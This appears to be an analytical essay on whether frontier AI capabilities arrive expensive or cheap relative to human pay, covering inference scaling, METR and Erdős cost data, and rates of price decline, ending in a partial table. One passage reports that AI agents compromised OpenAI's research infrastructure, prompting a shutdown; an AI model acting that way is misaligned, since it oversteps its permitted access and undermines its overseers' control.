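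The September figures measure how much work AI does, which can grow much faster than the pace of research. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 days of agent work show how much OpenAI delegates to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI found that over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than before, so AI may not explain the whole increase. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than these measures.

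Anthropic's index has weaknesses too. The company built it from internal messages and documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

Any step that AI does not speed up will limit the whole process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code, human review became the bottleneck. Anthropic described this as an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Under this law, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times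 faster. If it made 90% of the work ten times faster, research would go a little over five times faster. These figures are only illustrations, because a share of Anthropic's index is not a share of working time.

For the speed-up to sustain itself, each model would also have to shorten the wait for the next one, even as improvements became harder to find. If AI help cut the time between models from twelve months to nine and it then stayed at nine, research would be faster but would not keep accelerating. None of the figures from OpenAI or Anthropic shows that each new model is arriving sooner because of the last. Limited computing power may also slow progress, since new ideas need testing. Dean has the leading company use only 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers, even late in the scenario, because by then it would have plenty of research labour and would need the chips for experiments.

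Safety concerns can also limit internal use. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it moved its Astra model into more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the research workloads OpenAI analysed. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A laboratory may therefore delay internal use of its newest system for the same reasons it would delay a public release.

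Outsiders may also see more than the case for abrupt deployment assumes. They know about these bottlenecks and restrictions because the companies disclosed them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems comparable to what its own employees have. If every leading company did this, governments would get some warning, though customers might still be unable to buy the systems. The argument from internal use gives a strong reason why a laboratory would keep paying for an expensive system, but the evidence so far does not show how soon a cheap one would follow.

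### When a few runs are enough

Some results need to be produced only once, so many people could use them even if few could afford to run the system. If a laboratory spent $10 million on 1,000 hours of its $10,000-an-hour system and got a design for a better battery, manufacturers could use the design without anyone running the system again. A proof or a more efficient algorithm would spread even more easily, since copying it costs almost nothing.

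A developer that concentrated its spending on a few important tasks could get much better results than a model's training would suggest. In an example from Ord, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times as much inference compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, so this model would fall below the threshold despite performing like one trained with 100 times that amount.

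The most important result of running an expensive AI system might be a method for making it cheaper to run. If the method cut running costs by 99%, a system that cost $10,000 to run would cost $100 as soon as engineers had implemented the method. Most other discoveries would take longer to matter. For example, a new battery would have to be built and tested, and a new drug would need clinical trials.

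The laboratory also has to choose the right problem, or it may spend its $10 million on nothing but failed attempts. The best candidates are problems that the system is already close to solving and where a correct answer would be valuable and easy to recognise. A laboratory can't know in advance how many such problems there are.

A few runs of an expensive system would not count as abrupt deployment, because AI systems would not be doing a substantial share of the work. But a country that adopted AI lawyers and engineers gradually could still face a sudden change if somebody used an expensive system to find a new weakness in its computer networks.

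### What outsiders would see

If deployment is abrupt, a laboratory would probably first demonstrate the capability in private. It would find that its newest model could do a lawyer's job at $10,000 an hour, and would use it mainly for its own research and to produce training data. Outsiders might notice that the company was buying more chips or releasing less. They might also see an occasional surprising result, such as the solution to a well-known problem, without learning what it had cost.

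This period could last several months. The laboratory might offer the expensive version to a few customers, or skip that stage because its own researchers had better uses for the chips. Meanwhile it would train a model that was cheaper to run, perhaps using improvements found with the expensive one. The running cost would fall below a lawyer's pay before the general release, so customers would never see most of the drop.

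On release day, the new model might need no more computing power per task than the one it replaced. The laboratory could then switch its existing chips to the new model without turning customers away. Total use of AI might hardly change that day, but firms that already sent their simpler legal work to the old model could start giving the new one whole cases the same week. Other firms would have to set up access and learn to check the results. On the abrupt view, they would do so within months because the price would already be low.

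## What extra running cost buys, and how it compares with human pay

The argument for gradual deployment depends on a new capability costing more to run at first than people cost to employ. If most capabilities arrive cheaper than that, price won't hold back their deployment, and there will be no expensive period in which to prepare. So far, the comparison has varied greatly with the kind of work. Some hard puzzles cost a thousand times more to solve by machine than by hand when a model first solved them, while a lot of programming work seems to have become possible and cheap at about the same time.

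### The exchange rate between training and inference

By Ord's rule of thumb, running a model with ten times the usual inference compute improves its performance about as much as training it with five times the compute (10^0.7 ≈ 5). A model run with 1,000 times the inference compute, which is three tenfold increases, should therefore perform like one trained with about 5³, or 125, times as many operations.

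The 0.7 is a rough figure within a range of 0.5 to 1. Ord takes that range from work by Jones in 2021 and by Villalobos and Atkinson in 2023, the second of which was done for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Across that range, the thousandfold increase for the model in the example could be worth between about 30 and 1,000 times as much training.

We can also use the rule to ask what it takes to match a model with ten times the training. Inference compute has to rise about 27-fold, because 0.7 times 1.43 factors of ten makes one. Take the invented model from earlier, which cost $1 billion to train and five cents a run. Ten times the training would cost another $9 billion, while 27 times the inference would add about $1.29 to each run. If the developer expects fewer than about seven billion runs at the higher level, inference is the cheaper choice. (A larger model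 would also cost more to run, which raises the break-even point a little.)

For a demonstration on 1,000 tasks, the developer would pay about $1,300 instead of $9 billion. So a laboratory that wants to see the next level of capability has a strong reason to reach it first by spending on inference, even if it plans to train a better model for its customers. This is probably the best general argument that first demonstrations will be expensive to run.

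The rule stops working once a model reaches its plateau, where more spending on inference no longer improves performance. By the rule, 100,000 times the normal inference compute should be worth about 3,000 times the training compute, but Ord doubts that anyone could make good use of that much inference on a model at the level of GPT-4.

### How a logarithmic axis flatters the gains

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published a chart on which the score rose in a nearly straight line as inference compute increased. The compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplied the compute by the same amount. As Ord explains in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), a straight line on such a chart means that costs have to grow exponentially to keep the score rising at a steady rate.

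Suppose a model scores 20% on a test at $1 a question, 50% at $10 and 80% at $100. With cost on a logarithmic axis, the points form a straight line. On an ordinary axis, the curve rises steeply and then nearly flattens, because going from 20% to 50% costs an extra $9 a question, while going from 50% to 80% costs an extra $90. The prices are invented, but Ord finds that a hundredfold increase in inference often takes models from about 20% to about 80%.

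A straight line doesn't show that a model uses the extra compute cleverly either. In the 2024 paper *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues ran models up to thousands of times on the same problems and kept the best answer. On a logarithmic axis, their scores often rose in much the same way as o1's. Ord guesses that o1 does better than this brute-force method, but says OpenAI's chart gives little evidence of it.

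His main example is the set of puzzles on which o3 cost around $3,000 a task in December 2024, while an untrained person could do one for about $3. The cheaper version of o3 used more than ten times as much inference compute as the cheapest version of o1, and the more expensive one used more than 1,000 times as much. Nobody had published scores for the two models at the same cost, so much of the apparent improvement from o1 to o3 may have come from higher spending. OpenAI had also trained these versions of o3 on the benchmark, which makes the models harder to compare.

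The gradual picture's assumption was right for these puzzles, since the first system to do well cost about 1,000 times as much as a person, or 10,000 times if the later estimate of $30,000 a task is correct. But the puzzles were chosen because people find them easy, so the human price was unusually low. If the task were a week of legal work, a system that cost $3,000 a task might be no more expensive than a person.

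### Does training by reward make inference unavoidable?

Laboratories could avoid high running costs if they could get the same gains from further training, such as pre-training or reinforcement learning. Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning is a very expensive substitute for inference. He estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

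Ord got this ratio from the same o1 announcement, which had a second panel showing the effect of more reinforcement learning. Both panels used scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could see that each axis covered about a hundredfold range. Over that range, extra inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while extra reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so the second line was about half as steep. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would therefore require increasing compute by four factors of ten, instead of the two needed with inference.

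Ord checked the ratio against later models. A chart from the launch of o3 showed scores rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. He assumes o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, which by his ratio should be worth about three times as much inference, and OpenAI's charts roughly fit this. o3 in turn needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, from the next generation, on one test of programming and one of scientific knowledge.

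Increasing reinforcement learning added little to the cost of training at first, because developers had used so little of it. In Ord's illustration, using ten times as much might have raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once the two stages cost the same, as they appeared to with xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times larger.

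He then combined his ratio with the estimate that 1,000 times the inference compute matches 100 times the pre-training compute, which is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. He found that reinforcement learning compute would need to grow a million-fold to achieve the same gain, which he considers infeasible. In October 2025 he concluded that inference was the main form of compute scaling left, and that the largest gains would therefore come with higher running costs.

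Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of this argument. It agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well, that users pay for the extra length every time, and that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve on a task the model can already do. But it calls the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure weak, because Ord read slopes from a few points on a chart with no numbers on one axis.

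The slope also depends on the training method. Epoch AI cites a study in which one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. If laboratories have since doubled the slope that Ord measured, reinforcement learning would be about as effective as inference, and the 10,000-fold requirement would shrink to 100-fold. In 2024, OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient, because it was a small part of the training bill.

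Reinforcement learning also makes possible some tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference. Ord's ratio doesn't apply to these tasks, because more inference could not have replaced the training. The ratio is therefore useful for tasks in the middle of a model's range, but is little help in predicting when a wholly new capability will appear.

Even if Ord is right about the ratio, the longer outputs may not make AI expensive compared with people. A model that writes 30 times as much as its predecessor may be doing 30 times as much useful work.

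### Bigger tasks or higher prices

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, its researcher Ryan Greenblatt separates two reasons why a model can cost more to run. The model may be doing a larger task, which would also have cost more if a person had done it. Or spending on compute may be higher relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. Greenblatt uses "inference scaling" only for gains that come from raising that ratio.

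Suppose last year's model could do a one-hour job for $5, and a person would have charged $100. This year's model does a ten-hour job for $50, and a person would have charged $1,000. The model's bill has risen tenfold, but it still costs 5% as much as a person, and nothing stops a developer from repeating the improvement. Now suppose this year's model can do a harder kind of one-hour job, but only for $80. Most of its price advantage is gone, and another gain of the same kind would make it more expensive than the person.

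Greenblatt pictures this as a frontier, a curve showing the longest task a model can complete in half of its attempts at each budget. For people the frontier is a straight line, since twice the money buys twice the hours. He expects a model's frontier to start roughly parallel to the human one but at a lower cost, as the model uses more tokens for larger jobs. He then expects the curve to flatten, with each further gain requiring ever more compute. On problems whose answers are easy to check, he thinks there may be a long middle stretch in which, say, eight times the compute doubles the length of task the model can complete.

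In his account, a better model mainly extends the range in which costs stay proportional to the size of the task, so it can do longer jobs for the same small fraction of what a human would cost. He suspects most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but allows that some gains came from spending more relative to human pay. He thinks the methods behind the gold-medal scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad are a likely example.

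The curves in his post come from made-up data, as he acknowledges, so they illustrate his expectation but aren't evidence for it. To test that expectation, we need to know whether the cost of running models has grown faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

### What METR's tasks cost

The organisation METR estimates each AI model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model, working as an agent, succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly software tasks, and their length is how long skilled people take to do them. Ord notes in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that this measure ignores cost. METR lets models run until their performance stops improving, so the trend in time horizons may show what is possible rather than what is affordable.

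Ord used a chart that METR published with its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. The chart shows how each model's time horizon grew as METR allowed more spending on it. Ord divided the spending by the time horizon to get the cost of work that would take a person an hour. Human engineers on the same chart cost about $120 an hour.

Each model had what Ord calls a sweet spot, where its hourly cost was lowest. These lowest costs ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for o3, all well below human pay. Beyond the sweet spot, each additional minute of horizon cost more and more.

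| Model | Hourly cost on easier work | Hourly cost near the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350, on 90-minute tasks |

The models fail half the time on tasks at the limit of their ability. If a customer pays for every attempt, an hour of successful work costs twice the figure in the right-hand column, plus the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. Without the checking, o3 would then cost about $700 an hour, nearly six times as much as the engineer.

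Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He called this moderate evidence that the cost of the best performance was rising exponentially, and he expected practical uses to fall further and further behind METR's trend. But his caveats are serious. The chart covered few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date. The prices of the OpenAI models, whose hourly costs come closest to human pay, also seemed to be estimates based on o1, which may have made those models look several times too expensive.

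Dividing spending by the horizon can also overstate the cost of a task. The spending on METR's chart is a limit on each attempt, and a model often uses far less. Success on very long tasks also raises the estimated horizon. Suppose raising the limit from $10 to $40 lets a model finish a few four-hour tasks, raising its estimated horizon from 90 minutes to two hours. Ord's method would then put the cost of a two-hour task at $40, although the model might typically do one for $2.

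A later reanalysis of METR's public data avoided this problem by pricing each attempt from the tokens it used. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Across the leading models, successful attempts near the time horizon cost about 3% as much as a person, and this share had not risen as horizons grew. Even with spending capped at one thirty-second of human cost, the horizon had been doubling about every three months.

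Successful attempts probably cost less than average, since a model that finishes a task tends to finish it early. The reanalysis also had to estimate prices, and the share rose for models such as o1 and o3 when it included failures. But only a very large error would turn 3% into more than 100%. For software tasks of up to a few hours, Greenblatt's account fits the data better than Ord's. Even in Ord's figures, a model costs less than human pay over most of its range and more only in the last stretch before the plateau.

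### When people are still the better buy

METR's tasks have an end point, so a model either completes one or fails. Much research and engineering is open-ended, and a customer can always pay for more improvement. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure for this kind of work called the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would make the same progress. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

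METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500 because the estimate is so uncertain.

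METR then had AI agents start from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the results. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to a little over $3,000.

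The runs had budgets of up to $10,000. If a run spent the full amount and achieved a 1.5% improvement, each 1% cost about $6,700, more than twice what it cost with human labor. At $3,000, the same agent would have been about as cost-effective as a person. METR thinks its software was wasteful, because experiments on rented chips made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. A more efficient set-up would cost less, but METR doubts that it would improve the agents' best result.

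METR explains the pattern by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. An agent picks the low apples faster and more cheaply than a person but can't reach the higher ones, so running it a second time doesn't help much. A person works more slowly but can keep finding improvements.

On open-ended work, the same system can be cheaper or more expensive than a person, depending on how much improvement the customer wants. "Cost parity" is therefore better thought of as a budget that grows as models improve than as a date. METR's estimate comes from one contest, excludes teams of people and agents working together, and leaves out the models released in the summer of 2026. The Decoder reports that the agents' horizons were tiny compared with the roughly $250,000 of human effort that went into the contest.

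### Paying for open problems

Mathematics is a cleaner test of what spending can buy, because a computer can check a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 unsolved conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues such problems, chose the ones he thought most difficult and interesting. If a person had solved any of them, the result would have deserved a paper in a leading journal.

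Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, disproving one after 15 hours for $218 and proving another after 16 hours for $247. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, resolved none.

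OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers calculated its costs at an older model's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that ran to the $300 limit actually cost $545 to $572. The extra spending paid for one more solution, to a conjecture that Erdős posed in 1931 and called perhaps his first serious problem. The researchers left it out of the official score because it cost $405, which was over the limit.

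They also made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. These brought the total to five conjectures.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Each success cost little by the standards of professional mathematics, but most of the money went on failures. The official run cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions, or $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, so the extra $200,000 or so added three solutions at nearly $70,000 each. These figures are only a rough guide to the returns on extra spending, because the researchers varied the set-up and spent some of the money on conjectures that Astra had already resolved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns against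 treating the extra attempts as a benchmark result.

Whether $10,000 is more than human pay depends on how long a mathematician would need. If a mathematician costs an employer $120,000 a year, $10,000 pays for one month of work, but specialists had failed to settle most of these conjectures for decades. The comparison also slightly overstates the model's relative cost, because a mathematician would not usually have to write the proof in Lean. When another OpenAI model solved a well-known Erdős problem earlier in the year, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

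There was no price to compare for the other conjectures. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of them and solved none. It might have solved some with a budget of $10,000 or $100,000, but nothing in the results suggests that it was close.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions were in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs, which came from a different model that was not on sale. Since we don't know what OpenAI spent on each problem, we can't tell how much of the increase in solutions came from a better model and how much from a larger budget.

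First demonstrations often lack this information. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that when OpenAI announced in August that Astra had made ten advances in mathematics and computer science, it did not disclose how many other problems the model had failed to solve or what those attempts had cost. If a laboratory reports only the cost of its successes, a capability can seem far cheaper than it is. On the Erdős conjectures, the average success cost a few hundred dollars, but finding one cost at least $10,000 when failed attempts are included.

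The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that newer models gain more from additional inference compute than older ones did. This suggests that performance plateaus are rising, so a budget that was wasted on last year's model may be worth spending on this year's. That would make expensive demonstrations more common.

### The standard of an employee

Proofs and programming tasks are unusual because a computer or a set of tests can check the work. In November 2026, Epoch AI ran a test closer to ordinary employment, giving six models real tasks from its own staff's work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to the summary in its *Our latest work*.

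One small research organisation can't represent the whole economy, and its standard is partly a matter of judgement. But the result suggests that price isn't the main obstacle to replacing professionals. If more inference doesn't bring a model up to the standard, firms will need a better model even if the price falls.

A model can be worth paying for even if it is less capable than an employee. It might produce a draft that a person can correct in half the time the work usually takes, and the customer would compare the model's cost with the hours saved. This kind of use can grow gradually while full replacement remains impossible at any price.

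### Smooth scores and sudden jobs

Benchmark scores usually rise smoothly as spending increases, partly because a benchmark averages over many tasks. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a computer can check the answers. Ten attempts give it about a 10% chance of solving the problem at least once, 100 attempts give it 63%, and 300 give it 95%. Spending thirty times as much therefore turns a problem the model rarely solves into one it nearly always solves. If a benchmark contains hundreds of problems with different odds, the model becomes reliable on them at different budgets, so the total score climbs steadily.

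The Erdős conjectures show how much results on individual problems can differ within such an average. Astra solved conjecture 74 every time for less than $300, solved three others in only some of its attempts, and failed on most of the list. For a buyer interested in a single conjecture, success would have become likely within a narrow range of budgets or not come at all.

A model's success rate can rise more abruptly on whole jobs than on single problems, because many steps have to go right. If a legal case needs 50 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the case without an error about 8% of the time. At 99% a step, it succeeds about 61% of the time. A modest gain in reliability, which might come from more inference or from a better model, would therefore take the model from useless to usable. The change would be less sharp if the model could find and correct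 its own mistakes.

The budget at which people become the better buy can change in a similar way. Suppose a person's progress on an open-ended project equals the amount spent, x, in thousands of dollars, while an agent's progress is 2xᵃ, where a is less than one because its returns diminish. The two are equal when x = 2^(1/(1 − a)), so the agent is the better buy up to $4,000 if a is 0.5, $16,000 if a is 0.75, and about $1 million if a is 0.9. These numbers are invented, but METR expects agents' returns to eventually stop diminishing faster than people's, after which the expenditure horizon will have no limit. Agents could improve steadily for years while taking over only small projects, then become the better buy for large ones within one or two model generations.

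Spending more to run an existing model therefore tends to buy smooth gains until the plateau, and sudden changes come when a new model raises the plateau or makes each step more reliable. A capability can easily cost more than human work when it first appears if a laboratory reaches it by pushing a model close to its limit, as OpenAI did with o3's puzzles. It will probably cost much less than human work from the start if a new model brings it within the range where cost grows in proportion to the task, as seems to have happened with most of METR's software tasks. A laboratory can also demonstrate a capability at great expense with one model before the next model does the same work cheaply.

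## How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

If an AI system that can do a lawyer's job costs $10,000 an hour when it first appears, how long it stays expensive depends mainly on how fast the price of that ability falls. Estimates of the yearly fall range from less than twofold to more than sixtyfold. Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers track the price of a token, while others track the price of reaching a given score on a test.

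### What lowers the price

The cost of one attempt at a task is roughly the number of tokens the model uses, times the number of operations per token, times the cost of an operation. Because the three multiply, moderate improvements in each have a large combined effect. If a developer halves both the tokens and the operations per token while the cost of an operation falls by a third, an attempt costs one-sixth as much.

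Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at the MIT FutureTech research group consider the number of active parameters the most important factor in the price of a token. Active parameters are the weights a model uses to produce each token, and both the arithmetic and the data moved between chip and memory grow in proportion to their number. Distillation lowers this number by training a small model to give many of a large model's answers. A "mixture of experts" design also lowers it, by running only a few parts of the network for each token.

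Developers can also train a model to reach its answer in fewer tokens. Anthropic, for example, made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, according to Epoch AI. Better serving software makes each token cheaper to produce. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than having the large model write them one by one.

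Chips have improved more slowly than software. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 49% figure may understate the benefit for running models, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips.

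Competition can also lower a price without any technical progress, by forcing sellers to accept less profit. This can continue only until the price is close to the seller's cost.

### Estimates at a fixed score

In February 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. One of its examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. By December GPT-5.2, at low effort, could reach the same score with about 5 million. Each of the newer model's tokens cost a little over three times as much, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, or four- to fivefold a year.

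Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, reach the same range with far more data. They recovered old token prices from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks. One consists of difficult science questions, one of competition mathematics and one of software engineering tasks. They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

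log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × log(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × t

Here the price is the cost of running the whole benchmark and t is time, so β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a constant score. The main estimate leaves out any model that scored worse and cost more than an earlier one. For the remaining models, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. With every model included, it fell more slowly, by almost a factor of two. The estimate for software engineering is imprecise because it uses only 19 models.

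Gundlach and colleagues repeated the exercise with open-weight models to separate technical progress from competition. Anyone with suitable chips can run these models, so sellers can't charge much more than their costs. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, the researchers attributed about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms. Combining this with Epoch AI's figure for chips would give a fall of about 4.5-fold a year from technical progress alone, so most of the fall in price could continue after competition had eliminated the profits.

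The newest estimate shows a faster decline. *The Plunging Price of Thought*, published in September 2026 by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, tracked over time the cost of the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, counting all the tokens the model used. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. By comparison, the price of DNA sequencing fell 1.84-fold a year between 2001 and 2025.

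For a new capability, the average rate may matter less than the rate just after somebody first achieves it. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a newly reached score fell by 66% a quarter at first (about 75-fold a year) and by 32% a quarter two years later (nearly fivefold a year). This slowdown was clear on only three of the five benchmarks, but Gundlach and colleagues found something similar on the science questions, where the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

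One possible explanation, which Emberson and Roodman did not test, is that the first company to offer a capability can briefly charge a premium for it. If so, the cost of producing the answers may not have fallen as fast as the price, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes. Customers would benefit either way, but the laboratory could have used the model itself at the lower cost from the beginning, which helps the case for abrupt deployment.

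Older estimates were often higher. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* found that prices fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* found that costs halved about every two months on two sets of programming tasks, or about 64-fold a year. Epoch AI's older figures count only the price per token, so they leave out the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures differ from those partly for this reason, and partly because their data start later and cover more models.

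Meanwhile, the best models have become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on the benchmarks rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. Each new level of performance started at a higher price than the last and then became cheaper. If that continues, some capabilities will always be expensive to run, even if none stays expensive for long.

### A much slower index

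*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures something closer to an official price index, combining posted prices for text and code models with a capability scale fitted to scores on 64 benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of the average individual model fell by only about 7% a year. Adjusted for the rising capability of the models on sale, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. This is a fall by a factor of about 1.7 a year, compared with factors of five to 13 in the estimates above.

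The two kinds of estimate measure different things. Emberson and Roodman imagine a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job. Zhu covers the whole market, where most of the improvement came from new models that sold at about the same price as the weaker ones they replaced. Zhu's main index also measures price per token instead of per task. In the FrontierMath example, a per-token index would not have reflected the nearly ninefold drop in the number of tokens.

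Zhu also tracked the price per token of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability. The price fell by 37% a year when that level was the median of models on sale in January 2025, and by 57% a year when it was the 75th percentile. Both levels were well below the frontier. The faster fall at the higher level is at least consistent with what the other researchers found.

An index of the price per completed task would be more informative, but Zhu's data are not sufficient to build one. The quality-adjusted price rose by about 36% a year in a series that began in April 2025, rose by about 120% a year in one that began that September, and fell by about 38% a year in one that began in March 2026. The interval for each of these results includes no change. Zhu measured token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, and applied them to all the earlier months, so the series do not reflect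 changes in how many tokens a model used. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result that appeared in the first version of the paper.

The price of the cheapest capable model is the right measure of when an AI lawyer first becomes affordable. Zhu's figures suggest that law firms' actual costs would fall more slowly than this price, because a firm that spends six months testing a system before trusting it with cases can't switch every quarter.

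### The changing price of o3's puzzles

The starting price can be uncertain. In December 2024, OpenAI showed results for a preview of o3 at two settings on the puzzle test now known as ARC-AGI-1. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, reports that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, and got 82.8% of them right. The other setting used about 172 times as much compute and got 91.5%. OpenAI did not disclose what that setting cost, but 172 times $17 is about $2,900 per puzzle, close to the $3,000 that people quoted at the time.

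OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize later estimated its cost using the price of o1-pro. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* puts that estimate at about $200 a puzzle at the cheaper setting. The more expensive setting would then cost about $34,000 a puzzle, close to the figure of roughly $30,000 in Gülen's *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (2025). According to a note added to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the estimates now use the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. OpenAI had charged $600 per million output tokens for o1-pro, so the change should divide the estimates by about 7.5.

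| Basis for the price | Cheaper setting, per puzzle | More expensive setting, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| First figures, December 2024 | $17 | $2,900 |
| o1-pro's price, spring 2025 | $200 | $34,000 |
| o3-pro's price, later note | $27 | $4,600 |

The same model's runs therefore cost $2,900, $34,000 or $4,600 a puzzle, depending on the price list. The choice of score affects the cost even more. On a partly private set of puzzles, the model scored 76% at one setting, for $27 a puzzle, and 88% at the other, which cost 172 times as much.

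The price of the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 would be a poor guide to how fast the price of the preview's capability fell, because customers were paying less for a weaker model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* explains that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The Decoder reports that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI at low effort and 53% at medium, far below the preview.

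Following a fixed score avoids this problem, and Emberson and Roodman's science benchmark has an example that runs into 2026. At the start of 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model answered 81.25% of the questions correctly at an average of $0.30 each. (Pplware calls the model o3, but the release date it gives is that of the smaller o3-mini.) Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. The price therefore fell about 80-fold a year, which is far above the average but close to the 75-fold rate the study found for newly reached scores.

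### Time to cost parity

If a system costs C an hour at first demonstration, a person doing the same work costs w, and the price falls by a factor of k each year, then the time to cost parity in years is:

t = log(C / w) / log(k)

The price has to fall 200-fold to get from $10,000 an hour to $50. That takes 3.3 years if the price falls fivefold a year and 2.3 years if it falls tenfold a year.

| Assumed rate of decline | Yearly factor | Years from $10,000 to $50 |
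|---|---|---|
| Chips alone, from Epoch AI | 1.49 | 13.3 |
| Quality-adjusted price per token, from Zhu | 1.67 | 10.4 |
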